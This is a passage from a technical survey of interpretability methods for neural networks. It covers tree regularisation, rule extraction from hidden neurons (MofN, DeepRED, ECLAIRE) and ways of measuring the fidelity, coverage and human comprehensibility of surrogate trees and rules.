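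Wu and colleagues prefer this measure to the total number of tests because a tree may need a few long branches for unusual cases and still be quick to use on most inputs. However, a tree with a short average can still have branches too long for anyone to want to read.

### A second network that predicts the path length

Gradient descent cannot use the average path length directly, for the same reason it cannot train a hard tree. A tiny change to the network's weights usually leaves every label unchanged, so the program grows the same tree and the gradient is zero.

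Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the path length from the weights of the first:

1. During training, save the main network's weights W and calculate the true average path length for each saved version.
2. Train the estimator on these pairs to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true path length.
3. Use the estimator's output as the penalty. It changes smoothly with W, so gradient descent can reduce it.
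4. Repeat steps 1 and 2 at intervals, because the estimator becomes unreliable as the weights move away from those it has seen.

The estimator is hard to train because it has few examples relative to the number of weights. In the first toy experiment, the main network had layers of 100, 100 and 10 neurons, with about 11,400 weights and biases in total, and the estimator typically learned from 50 pairs. This can work only because the estimator doesn't have to be accurate far from the current weights. Wu and colleagues add random weight settings and restarted networks to its training data, and discard old pairs.

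The extra training time is moderate if the estimator is retrained rarely. On speech data, a pass through the training examples took 2,116 seconds with an ordinary penalty and 3,977 seconds when it included retraining the estimator. Retraining only every 25th pass reduced the average to 2,191 seconds per pass.

### Toy, sepsis and HIV experiments

In the toy experiment, the true boundary between two classes of points was a parabola, and 10% of the labels near it were wrong. Wu and colleagues compared tree regularisation with the standard L1 and L2 penalties, which penalise the absolute values and the squares of the weights. Tree regularisation gave a higher AUC than either where the average path length was below 5. Its boundaries consisted of horizontal and vertical pieces, while strong L1 and L2 penalties reduced the boundary to a straight line that fitted poorly.

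The main experiments used gated recurrent networks. The exact methods do not apply to these, but a surrogate tree can still be fitted because fitting requires only the network's inputs and outputs. On an artificial sequence task, the tree-regularised network reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while networks trained with L1 or L2 regularisation reached that AUC only with average path lengths of more than 25.

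The medical data came from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. A speech task was to recognise consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b":

| Task | Average path length | Gain in AUC | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, several outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.1 | 81–93% |
| HIV, low count of CD4 immune cells | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
| HIV, not taking drugs as prescribed | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 90% |
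| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.1 | 85% |

The gains are relative to other methods at the same path length. Wu and colleagues measured fidelity on networks of a somewhat different size, so the last column is only a rough guide to the networks in the other columns. They consider paths of up to 25 tests short enough to follow by hand, though that is a lot for a busy doctor. The most accurate networks needed longer paths. For predicting which sepsis patients would need a ventilator, the network with an AUC of 0.88 needed paths averaging 60 tests. Combining the network with a simpler sequence model reduced the average to 28, but a person must then understand that model as well.

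A sepsis specialist found the ventilator tree sensible because its tests all concerned breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital surprised him, because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue that variables were missing from the data. But this tree had the lowest fidelity of all the outcomes, 81%, so it disagreed with the network on nearly one prediction in five. One should first check whether the network also makes these strange predictions, as Bastani and colleagues did with the diabetes forest.

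### Why not use the tree itself?

The usual reason to keep a network that a small tree imitates well is that the network is more accurate. Any difference in the accuracy of their class predictions must come from the inputs on which they disagree, and the tree does not explain the network's predictions on those inputs. On the congressional votes, for example, TREPAN's tree and the network disagreed on 4.1% of the test cases, and the network was 1.4 percentage points more accurate. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the network was right in about two-thirds of those cases.

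Wu and colleagues show that their regularised networks are more accurate than trees grown directly from the data with the same average path length. Because this comparison uses the network's accuracy but the imitating tree's path length, it does not show that the imitating tree is more accurate than the tree grown from the data. Anyone who wants to use the imitating tree to make decisions needs to measure its accuracy separately.

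In many cases it is best to use the tree instead of the network, as Frosst and Hinton suggest when an explanation is essential. Training the network was still useful if the distilled tree is better than one grown directly from the data. The distilled tree is also worth comparing with even simpler models, because Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that some surrogates with high fidelity to a network predicted the data less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

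If the network stays in use, one can run the tree beside it and show the tree's path as an explanation only when both predict the same class. This does not prove that the two arrive at the class in similar ways, but it at least excludes the cases where their predictions differ and the path would be misleading.

### One tree for each group of inputs

On a hard task, there may be no network that is both accurate and close to one small tree. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this and propose using several trees. They point out that doctors do not expect the same rules to apply to all patients.

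Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) develop the idea in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*. Experts first divide the inputs into groups they find meaningful, such as surgical and medical patients. The paper calls these groups "regions", but they are unrelated to the linear regions of a ReLU network. Each group gets its own tree and its own estimator of the average path length.

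Penalising the sum of the path lengths worked badly, because training could reduce the sum by making an easy group's boundary trivial while a harder group's stayed complicated. Penalising only the longest path length avoided this, but training then took about nine times as long, probably because two groups alternated as the most complicated. The final version uses the sparsemax function to divide the penalty among the few groups with the longest paths. For example, path lengths of 5, 4.6 and 2 get weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so the third group is not penalised.

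Wu and colleagues tried this on a toy problem in which the true boundary moves up and down across five rectangles. There were 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points:

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Five trees, sum of path lengths | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Five trees, longest path length | 92.9% | 8.1 |
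| Five trees, sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

This problem suits the method because the groups match the true structure. Four public data sets had no experts to define the groups, so a clustering program made them. The regional version was still the most accurate for short paths, though these groups may mean little to a reader. When the penalty was very strong, the networks did no better than separate trees grown from each group's data.

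The medical experiments divided intensive-care patients by severity of illness or by hospital unit, and HIV patients by the state of their immune system. At short path lengths the regional version again gave a higher AUC than the single-tree version, which often stayed as complicated as an unregularised network. Average fidelity over all the real data sets was about 89%. For one high-risk HIV group, a single clinician preferred the network's tree to one grown directly from the data, because its tests included more genetic information about drug resistance.

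The original method was less dependable than *Beyond Sparsity* suggested. In that paper, seven of ten runs on the artificial sequence task produced trees with identical structure, but in the follow-up Wu and colleagues report that repeated runs often ended with different networks and that the estimator was very sensitive to its settings. They mixed saved weights to create more training pairs for the estimator, fixed the random choices in the tree-growing program, and pruned tests that make no difference. The first change reduced the estimator's average squared error from 0.069 to 0.015, and in a separate comparison the second reduced it from 0.116 to 0.024. Without these changes, the penalty had little effect or produced strange boundaries.

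### Sharp steps and gentle slopes

Whatever groups are chosen, the output of an axis-aligned tree with constant leaves still jumps from one value to another at each boundary, while a ReLU network's output is continuous. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies how this difference affects a network that has to reproduce a tree, the reverse of distillation.

Kumar considers networks with one hidden layer of any width and measures their complexity by Radon total variation. For a function of one variable, this is essentially the total amount by which its slope changes. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a slope of 10, so its slope changes by 10 at the bottom and 10 at the top, for a total of 20. Over a width of 0.01 the total is 200, and for a sudden step it is infinite. Kumar proves that the 0/1 output of an axis-aligned tree has infinite complexity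 for any number of variables.

With two or more variables, replacing the steps with ramps does not generally help, because each neuron in a single hidden layer bends the output along an entire straight line, while the edges of a box stop at its corners. A second hidden layer removes this particular obstacle because it can make boundaries turn, as in the example network. Blurring the whole tree does give a finite complexity, but Kumar's upper bound for it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

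The conflict disappears if only the class matters. Kumar constructs a smooth function of finite complexity that equals 1 inside a box and is lower everywhere outside, so a threshold at 1 recovers the box exactly. Four ReLU neurons can do the same for the square where x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1:

s = −ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x2 − 1).

The score s is zero inside the square and negative outside, so the test s ≥ 0 gives the correct class for every input. Unlike a 0/1 output, s falls without limit as the input moves away from the square. At x1 = 1.001 the score is only −0.001, so a tiny error in training can move the boundary. Lowering the threshold to −0.1 gives a slightly larger square with its corners cut off.

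Average path length depends only on the predicted classes, so Kumar's result does not rule out tree regularisation. The result may help explain why L2 penalties do not produce tree-like networks. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, penalising squared weights also limits this measure of complexity, and so favours gentle slopes over sharp steps. In Kumar's experiments with a five-dimensional box, a weight-based estimate of the complexity rose from 24 to 375 as the width grew from 8 to 256 neurons.

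A small tree distilled from a network can match nearly all of the network's yes/no decisions and still give very different probabilities. A lender who sets interest rates by the predicted probability of default, for example, would need to compare the tree's probabilities with the network's, as well as their decisions.

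## Extracting if-then rules from hidden neurons

The surrogate trees in the last section use only the network's inputs and outputs. Other methods also use its hidden neurons. They describe each neuron by rules over the layer before it, then combine these into rules over the inputs, such as "if income is below 20,000 and debts are above 5,000, then refuse". The hope is that the hidden layers already contain useful intermediate concepts, which a tree grown on the inputs alone would have to reconstruct.

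The usual names for these approaches come from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). *Decompositional* methods work through the network neuron by neuron. *Pedagogical* methods, such as TREPAN, use only the network's inputs and outputs, and *eclectic* methods mix the two. The boundaries are not sharp. Nguyen and colleagues classify the program MofN as decompositional, while Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen call it eclectic in *DeepRED* (2016). MofN analyses one neuron at a time, but it also runs training examples through the network to decide which connections to discard.

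### Rules that count conditions

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, developed MofN, a method for extracting rules from networks with sigmoid neurons. They assume that after training, each neuron's output is close to 0 or 1. Each connection then contributes its whole weight or nothing, and a neuron switches on when these contributions add up to more than a threshold. Extracting rules means finding the combinations of inputs that switch the neuron on.

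Listing all those combinations works for small networks but gives long, repetitive rule sets. Four rules with three conditions each, for example, may only express "at least 3 of these 4 conditions hold". MofN looks for such counting rules directly:

1. Group each neuron's connections by similar weight, and replace the weights in a group with their average.
2. Remove groups that can never change whether the neuron is on, or that never do so for a training example.
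3. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to repair the damage from the first two steps.
4. Write each neuron as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
5. Where five or fewer rules without weights can replace that rule, use them instead.

In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a neuron has four weak connections with an average weight of 1.1 and three strong ones with an average weight of 6.1. One strong connection and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong ones add up to 12.2. For any threshold between those values, the weak connections don't affect whether the neuron activates, so the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

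They tested the method on two problems about DNA, with 106 sequences in one and 1,000 in the other. The first was to recognise promoters, the places where a cell starts to read a gene. The second was to find splice junctions, the borders of stretches that the cell cuts out. An exhaustive search that stopped at a set number of rules served as the comparison:

| | MofN | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
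| Fidelity, promoters | 99% | 87% |
| Fidelity, splice junctions | 93% | 86% |
| Rules, promoters | 9 (one network) | 322 |
| Rules, splice junctions | fewer than 21 | 364 |

Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's run time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per neuron, while an unrestricted search's run time grows exponentially. They don't report run times in seconds.

The fidelity figures come from training examples, nearly all of which the networks classified correctly. When the network misclassified an example, MofN's rules gave the same answer as the network only 10% of the time on promoters and 31% on splice junctions. The rules therefore classify well but usually fail to reproduce the network's mistakes, which are often what an auditor most wants to understand.

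The extracted rules were more useful for learning about the subject. The promoter network started with rules from the biological literature, and during training it stopped using the group about how the DNA helix twists. One program that revises such rules without a network also dropped that group, and another seldom used it.

The method's main limitation is that it starts with a network built from existing rules. Towell and Shavlik built each network this way before training it, so most hidden neurons had a name and their weights already formed loose groups. A network trained from random weights lacks these names and groups.

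### What changes with ReLU

A ReLU neuron's output can be any positive number, so we can't tell how much a neuron contributes just from knowing that it is on. In the example network, the inputs (2, −1) and (1.2, 0) have the same activation pattern, 101, but y is 3 for the first and −0.6 for the second. The network puts these two inputs in different classes, but no rule based only on which neurons are on can separate them.

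Rules for a ReLU network therefore need conditions with thresholds, such as h1 > 1.5. The extraction program normally chooses the thresholds by growing trees on examples, so they depend on the data as well as the weights. Rules built from these thresholds are usually inexact. The example network's class is "yes" when h1 − h2 > 1.5, and no finite set of thresholds on h1 and h2 separately can reproduce that slanted boundary everywhere.

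In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrain the network to make its rules easier to extract. As with tree regularisation, the extracted rules describe the retrained network.

### DeepRED, one layer at a time

Zilke and colleagues extended an earlier method for one hidden layer, CRED, to networks with several. Their program, DeepRED, does the following for each class:

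1. Run the training examples through the network and record the output of every hidden neuron.
2. Grow a tree that predicts the network's class from the last hidden layer, and read off its rules.
3. For each condition in those rules, label every example by whether it meets the condition. Grow a tree that predicts this label from the layer before.
4. Repeat step 3 until all the conditions concern the network's inputs.
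5. Working back from the output, replace each condition with the rules that describe it. Delete rules that contradict themselves and conditions that others make redundant.

In the example network, the last hidden layer gives an exact rule, "if g > 0.5, then yes". On the square used for the surrogate trees (x1 from 0 to 2, x2 from −1 to 1), a good approximation to g > 0.5 is

h1 > 1.5 and h2 ≤ 0.25,

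which gives the network's class on 99.6% of the square. Both conditions have slanted boundaries in terms of the inputs, so they need approximating in turn:

- h1 > 1.5 if x1 > 1.4 and x2 ≤ 0.2, or if x1 > 0.8 and x2 ≤ −0.4
- h2 ≤ 0.25 if x1 ≤ 1.5, or if x2 ≤ 0.5

Either rule for h1 can combine with either rule for h2, so substitution gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules. Two of them are special cases of the other two, which leaves

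- if x1 > 1.4 and x2 ≤ 0.2, then yes
- if x1 > 0.8 and x2 ≤ −0.4, then yes.

These rules agree with the network on 95.2% of the square, the same as the four-test surrogate tree in the previous section. Going through the hidden layers did not improve agreement here, because both methods have to approximate a slanted line with single-variable tests.

The number of rules grows quickly with each substitution. Suppose a rule has three conditions and each condition has four rules. Substitution turns the original rule into 4³ = 64 rules. If the four rules for each condition also have three conditions each, every combined rule has nine conditions, and substituting through one more layer turns each combined rule into 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, or about 17 million in all. Deleting contradictory rules reduces the total, but the program may run out of memory before it can delete enough of them.

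This happened often in the experiments, which allowed each run 10 GB of memory and 24 hours:

| Network's task | Hidden layers | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s against other digits (MNIST) | 10, 5 | 4 of 21 |
| Recognising one printed letter | 40, 30 | 26 of 36 |
| Artificial task, hard for trees | 10, 5 | 11 of 36 |
| Artificial task, easy for trees | 10, 5 | 23 of 36 |
| Exclusive-or of eight inputs | 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 of 12 |

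About 46% of the runs failed, most of them because they ran out of memory. No MNIST run succeeded until a preliminary step removed unimportant pixels from the network.

DeepRED did best on exclusive-or, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of the eight inputs equal 1. From 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, it extracted rules that matched the network on all 256. The C4.5 program, trained on the network's answers alone, never did better than chance on unseen combinations. DeepRED's rules contain 1,024 conditions, the same total as 128 rules with eight conditions each, which is the minimum for this kind of rule.

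This works because the hidden neurons first combine the inputs in pairs and then combine the results, so the examples only have to cover every combination of values within each pair. With four inputs, 4 of the 16 possible examples can be enough. But Zilke and colleagues set this network's weights by hand, and a trained network may not divide the problem so neatly.

Zilke and colleagues' other results were mixed. DeepRED's best rules beat the black-box tree's on the artificial task that compares variables with one another, which is hard for ordinary trees, but the tree was clearly better on the easy artificial task. Giving DeepRED more training examples often lowered its fidelity, and they did not find out why.

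### ECLAIRE: replacing whole rules

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by substituting for whole rules instead of single conditions. Their program, ECLAIRE, works as follows:

1. For each hidden layer separately, grow a tree that predicts the network's class from that layer, and read off its rules.
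2. For each rule, label every training example by whether it meets all the rule's conditions at once.
3. Grow a tree that predicts this label directly from the inputs. Each branch ending in "true" becomes a rule for the original rule's class.
4. Pool the rules from all the layers. For a new input, the rules that apply vote on the class, and a default class covers inputs to which none applies.

In the earlier count, a rule with three conditions became 64 rules. ECLAIRE replaces all three conditions with one tree, so if four of the tree's branches end in "true", the result is four rules. Each additional rule or layer adds to the total number of rules instead of multiplying it. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of layers and the number of neurons in the widest layer, and with the cube of the number of examples. Errors also accumulate less, because each final rule is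 at most two approximations away from the network, however deep the network is.

The drawback is that the final rules no longer show how one layer builds on another. Step 3 applies distillation to a condition inside the network, and the hidden layers are used mainly to choose which conditions to imitate.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a faster version of DeepRED and with a black-box baseline, which grows an ordinary tree on the network's predictions and turns it into rules. Each cell gives the fidelity, the number of rules and the running time on a 2016 laptop, averaged over five runs:

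| Data | Black-box tree | DeepRED, faster version | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or with 8 irrelevant variables | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
| Breast cancer, immune-stain subtype | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue subtype | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
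| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
| Printed letters | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED. It had higher fidelity and ran faster on all six problems, although it produced more rules on MiniBooNE, where DeepRED could finish only with heavy pruning. Its rule counts also varied much less between runs. On exclusive-or, the standard deviation was 16 rules for ECLAIRE and about 16,000 for DeepRED, which was larger than DeepRED's average. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plausibly attribute DeepRED's variation to the multiplication, which magnifies small differences between trees.

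The comparison with the black-box tree is much less favourable. Except on exclusive-or, ECLAIRE used two to ten times as many rules as the tree, and its fidelity was at most two percentage points higher. On the letters, its fidelity was lower. Adding the original inputs as one more layer raised the letters result to 64.7%, but with 1,842 rules. The tissue-subtype figures are also less impressive than they look, because about 91% of the patients belong to one class, and a single rule that always predicts that class might agree with the network nearly as often.

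Exclusive-or is the exception because neither of the two relevant variables is informative alone. An algorithm that grows a tree one test at a time finds no useful first test and stops, whereas the network's hidden layers have already combined the variables. ECLAIRE's rules seldom used the eight irrelevant variables, while many of DeepRED's rules did. It makes sense to try the black-box tree first, and to extract rules from the hidden neurons if the tree's fidelity is poor and the relevant variables seem to matter only in combination.

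### A derivation from symbols

In *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (April 2025), Seidel and Borghoff propose building a tree from the paths that individual inputs take through the network. They treat each input variable as a role and its value as a filler, so that "altitude = flat" is one symbol. For each input, their procedure computes all the neurons' outputs and works back from the decision, keeping each neuron that sends a "sufficiently relevant" weighted value to a neuron already kept. It attaches to each kept neuron the input values that were relevant to it. This gives one decision path per input, with a sub-path for each hidden layer, and the procedure merges these paths into a tree.

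Seidel and Borghoff give no cut-off for "sufficiently relevant", and the choice can determine whether the tree is equivalent to the network. Suppose the cut-off for the example network is a fifth of the largest value arriving at a neuron. At (2, 0.2), neuron 3 receives 1.8 from neuron 1 and −0.2 from neuron 2, so the procedure drops neuron 2. Neuron 1 receives 2 from x1 and −0.2 from x2, so the procedure drops x2 too, leaving a path with the single symbol "x1 = 2". The input (2, 0.3) gives the same path. But y is 0.2 at the first input and −0.2 at the second, so this path would have to lead to both "yes" and "no".

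A prototype program carries out the steps, including for convolutional layers and max pooling. Seidel and Borghoff say it proves that the derivation can be "efficiently implemented", but they don't report its fidelity, tree sizes or running times. Their claim of equivalence is therefore much weaker than the exactness proofs for trees that keep every effective weight.

### Exact rules and contradictory ones

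If-then rules can reproduce a ReLU network exactly if their conditions may contain weighted sums. The inequalities that Woods and colleagues read from each region are such rules, and they have the problems of length and number described earlier.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) keeps exactness by using a different logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, and one form of "a and b" has the value max(0, a + b − 1), which is the output of a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1. If a is 0.7 true and b is 0.6 true, the conjunction is 0.3 true.

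The basic method applies to networks with whole-number weights whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. It first rewrites the network using neurons whose output is capped at 1. It then gives each neuron a formula and substitutes the formulas into one another, which produces a single formula that computes the same function as the network. This formula can become very long because it repeats a neuron's formula every time that neuron's output is used. It can also be hard to interpret, since few people understand intuitively what "0.3 true" means in a long chain of conditions.

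Rules extracted by approximation can also conflict, which is why ECLAIRE uses a vote. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies how hard it is to tell whether any ReLU network could satisfy a given set of rules. If the rules only require the output to rise or fall with a variable, some network always can, because a constant output violates none of them. For ordinary if-then rules, oblique rules and M-of-N rules, the problem is co-NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses rules that require the output to be zero everywhere and to equal the value of a logical formula on all inputs of zeros and ones. A network can satisfy both requirements only if the formula is never true, and checking that is a standard hard problem.

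## Measuring fidelity, coverage and comprehensibility

The fidelity figures in the last two sections are hard to compare because researchers measured them on different inputs, sometimes with different formulas, and seldom reported what a trivial surrogate would have scored. High fidelity also doesn't mean that people can use the extracted tree or rules, so usability has to be measured separately.

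### Fidelity and accuracy

For class predictions, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network agree, while accuracy is the share on which a model matches the true labels. If a network is 90% accurate and a tree has a fidelity of 95% on the same inputs, the tree's accuracy must lie between 85% and 95%, because the two disagree on only 5% of inputs. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity, since two models that are both 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different ones.

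A surrogate can also be faithful to a poor model. The random forest from which Bastani and colleagues extracted their diabetes tree had an F1 score of 0.24 against the patients' true outcomes, so a tree that copied the forest perfectly would have the same score.

For numerical outputs, the usual measure is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. Its size depends on the units, so it needs something to compare it with. When Bastani and colleagues imitated a network that predicts the fuel economy of cars, their tree had a mean squared difference of 2.37 from the network, while the network's own error against the true values was 13.77. For student grades the two figures were 4.27 and 6.60, so that tree was a much looser copy relative to the network's own error. One can remove the units by calculating

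R² = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (variance of the network's outputs),

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always gives the network's average output.

### The example network on a rectangle

Suppose the inputs of the example network are spread evenly over the rectangle where x1 runs from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 1. The network's class is "yes" when x1 − x2 > 1.5 and x2 < 0.25, which covers 14.8% of the rectangle. The surrogate "yes if x1 is above 1.5 and x2 below 0.25" is wrong only in the triangle where x2 is below 0.25 and x1 lies between 1.5 and 1.5 + x2. The triangle has an area of 1/32 and the rectangle an area of 4, so the surrogate and the network disagree on 0.8% of inputs.

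| Inputs | Share of the rectangle | Fidelity of the surrogate | Fidelity of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rectangle | 100% | 99.2% | 85.2% |
| Network output y between −0.5 and 0.5 | 17.2% | 95.5% | 53.4% |
| x1 from 1.5 to 1.75, x2 from 0 to 0.25 | 1.6% | 50% | 50% |

Here, a surrogate with no tests reaches 85% fidelity by always giving the network's most common answer. Any report of fidelity should therefore include this baseline. The surrogate with two tests removes about 95% of the baseline's disagreement with the network.

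The F1 score depends on which class counts as positive. If "yes" is the positive class, the surrogate scores 0.974 and one that always answers "no" scores 0. But if "no" is the positive class, always answering "no" scores 0.92, so F1 guards against such a surrogate only when the rarer class is the positive one. F1 also isn't comparable with a plain percentage of agreement. Bastani and colleagues report F1 for problems with two classes and the percentage of agreement for problems with more.

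All the surrogate's mistakes lie in the strip in the last row, where it is no more accurate than a coin toss. It predicts "yes" throughout the strip, so every applicant there for whom the network predicts "no" would get an explanation for a "yes". The strip is an unfair test because it was chosen where the surrogate was known to fail, and a choice like that can make any surrogate look bad. The middle row is fairer because it picks out close calls using only the network's output. The decision boundary, where the class changes, generally runs through the inside of linear regions rather than along their borders, so being near a region's border does not by itself make an input a close call.

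A surrogate that predicts the network's classes accurately may predict its outputs less accurately. If the surrogate keeps its two tests but predicts the network's average output in each part, which is 0.44 inside the "yes" box and −0.90 outside it, the mean squared difference from y is 0.062. The variance of y is 0.298, so R² is only 0.79.

### Coverage, overlap and conflict

A tree sends every input to exactly one leaf, but a set of rules may leave gaps or give two answers at once. Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule, or at least one rule in a set, applies. Two rules overlap where both apply, and they conflict where they overlap and predict different classes. On the same rectangle, consider three rules:

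- A: if x1 > 1.5 and x2 < 0.25, then yes
- B: if x1 ≤ 2, then no
- C: if x2 ≥ 0.5, then no

Rule A covers 15.6% of the inputs, and B and C cover 50% each. B and C overlap on 25%, which is harmless because they assign the same class. A and B conflict on 3.1%. No rule applies to the 12.5% of inputs where x1 is above 2 and x2 lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the rule set needs a default class there.

With "no" as the default, the rule set's fidelity is 99.2% if A takes precedence in the conflict and 97.7% if B does. A list of rules is therefore incomplete without its default and its method of resolving conflicts, whether a fixed order or a vote.

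Fidelity also needs to be measured for each rule on the inputs it covers. Rule A agrees with the network on 95% of the inputs it covers, and rule C agrees on all of its inputs. This figure should be reported with coverage, because fidelity alone would favour rules that apply to very few inputs and coverage alone would favour rules that are too broad.

### Size

The common measures of a tree's size are the number of leaves, the depth (the longest path from the root) and the average path length, which tree regularisation penalises. For rules, people count the rules and the conditions in each. These measures leave out the number of variables in each test. The exact class tree for the example network tests x2 < 0.25 and then x1 − x2 > 1.5, while the surrogate tests x2 < 0.25 and then x1 > 1.5. Both have three leaves, a depth of 2 and an average path length of 1.25, but the exact tree's second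 test uses two variables and the surrogate's uses one. For a network with 784 inputs, the number of variables per test can matter more than all the other measures.

### Held-out data, shifted data and repeated extraction

One should measure fidelity on inputs that were not used to grow the tree, for the same reason that one measures accuracy on held-out data. The network can label any number of new inputs, so the test can be large even without true labels. With 1,000 random inputs from the rectangle, about 16 would fall in the troublesome strip, and the tree and the network would disagree on about 8. The measured fidelity could easily be anywhere from 98.7% to 99.8% by chance.

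Shifted data (inputs from a different distribution) are a harder test. On the square used for the earlier surrogates, where x1 runs from 0 to 2 and x2 from −1 to 1, the same surrogate's fidelity falls from 99.2% to 86.7%. It falls because negative values of x2 are now common, and the network outputs "yes" for many of those inputs with x1 below 1.5. A lender could similarly measure fidelity on last year's applicants, or on those from another region.

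Growing the tree again from new samples shows how much of it is due to chance. The earlier comparison of ten extracted diabetes trees did this by counting how often the same test appeared in the same place. That count is strict, since thresholds of 50 and 51 are treated as a complete mismatch, and two trees can arrange the same rules in a different order. The trees' predictions are therefore worth comparing too.

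Two surrogates with the same fidelity can give different reasons for the same decision. Raising the tree's threshold on x1 from 1.5 to 1.75 leaves its fidelity on the rectangle at exactly 99.2%, because the new errors fill a triangle of the same size on the other side of the network's boundary. For an applicant with x1 = 1.6 and x2 = 0.3, the original tree gives a low x2 as the only reason for rejection, while the new tree also gives a low x1.

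The difference can be more serious when variables move together. Suppose the data contain a third variable, x3, which always equals x1 but which the network does not use. The rule "yes if x3 is above 1.5 and x2 below 0.25" has the same fidelity as before but uses the wrong variable. Testing on held-out data cannot expose the error, because x3 equals x1 there too, but changing x3 alone and rerunning the network can, because the network's output stays the same.

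The same kind of check works for variables that the network does use. At (1.6, 0.2), lowering x2 to 0.05 changes the network's class from "no" to "yes", while the surrogate predicts "yes" at both points. One can change one variable at a time for many inputs and count how often the network and the surrogate respond the same way. This is a better test than fidelity if people will use the tree to find out what to change.

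### How well people follow trees and rules

Size is only a stand-in for comprehensibility. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It separates this from plausibility, which is how readily people accept a model as an explanation. In the paper's study of plausibility, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgements about rules from four domains. They showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two domains they preferred longer ones. Plausibility judgements are therefore a poor measure of comprehensibility.

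Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules by how accurately, quickly and confidently business students used them. The students, who had no experience of any of these formats, classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid. A tree may therefore not be the natural format for everyone, although a table needs a column or row for every combination and soon becomes unwieldy.

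In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. People's average ratings of how hard each tree was to understand had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, but only 0.57 with depth. The time people took to answer depended most on how deep in the tree they had to look. A large tree can therefore be quick to use for most cases if the answers for those cases lie near the root.

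Piltaver and colleagues also tested a score that adds up the number of branches at each node on the way to a leaf, weighted by the share of examples that reach the leaf. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.94. In a binary tree, every node has two branches, so this score is exactly twice the average path length. The result gives some support to the penalty used in tree regularisation, but it rests on 11 trees, some of them not binary and all small enough to take in at a glance. Regularised networks with paths of 20 or 25 tests are far outside that range.

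Variable names mattered almost as much as tree size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred meaningful names to random ones by 1.54 points, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. Extracted trees whose tests refer to "neuron 17" or "pixel 403" have the same disadvantage as trees with random names.

### Which kinds of complexity cost the most

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied sets of rules in a more controlled way. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out the model's answer, checked a proposed answer, or decided if changing one fact would change whether a proposed answer was correct. The analysis included the 367 of 900 recruits who passed the practice questions.

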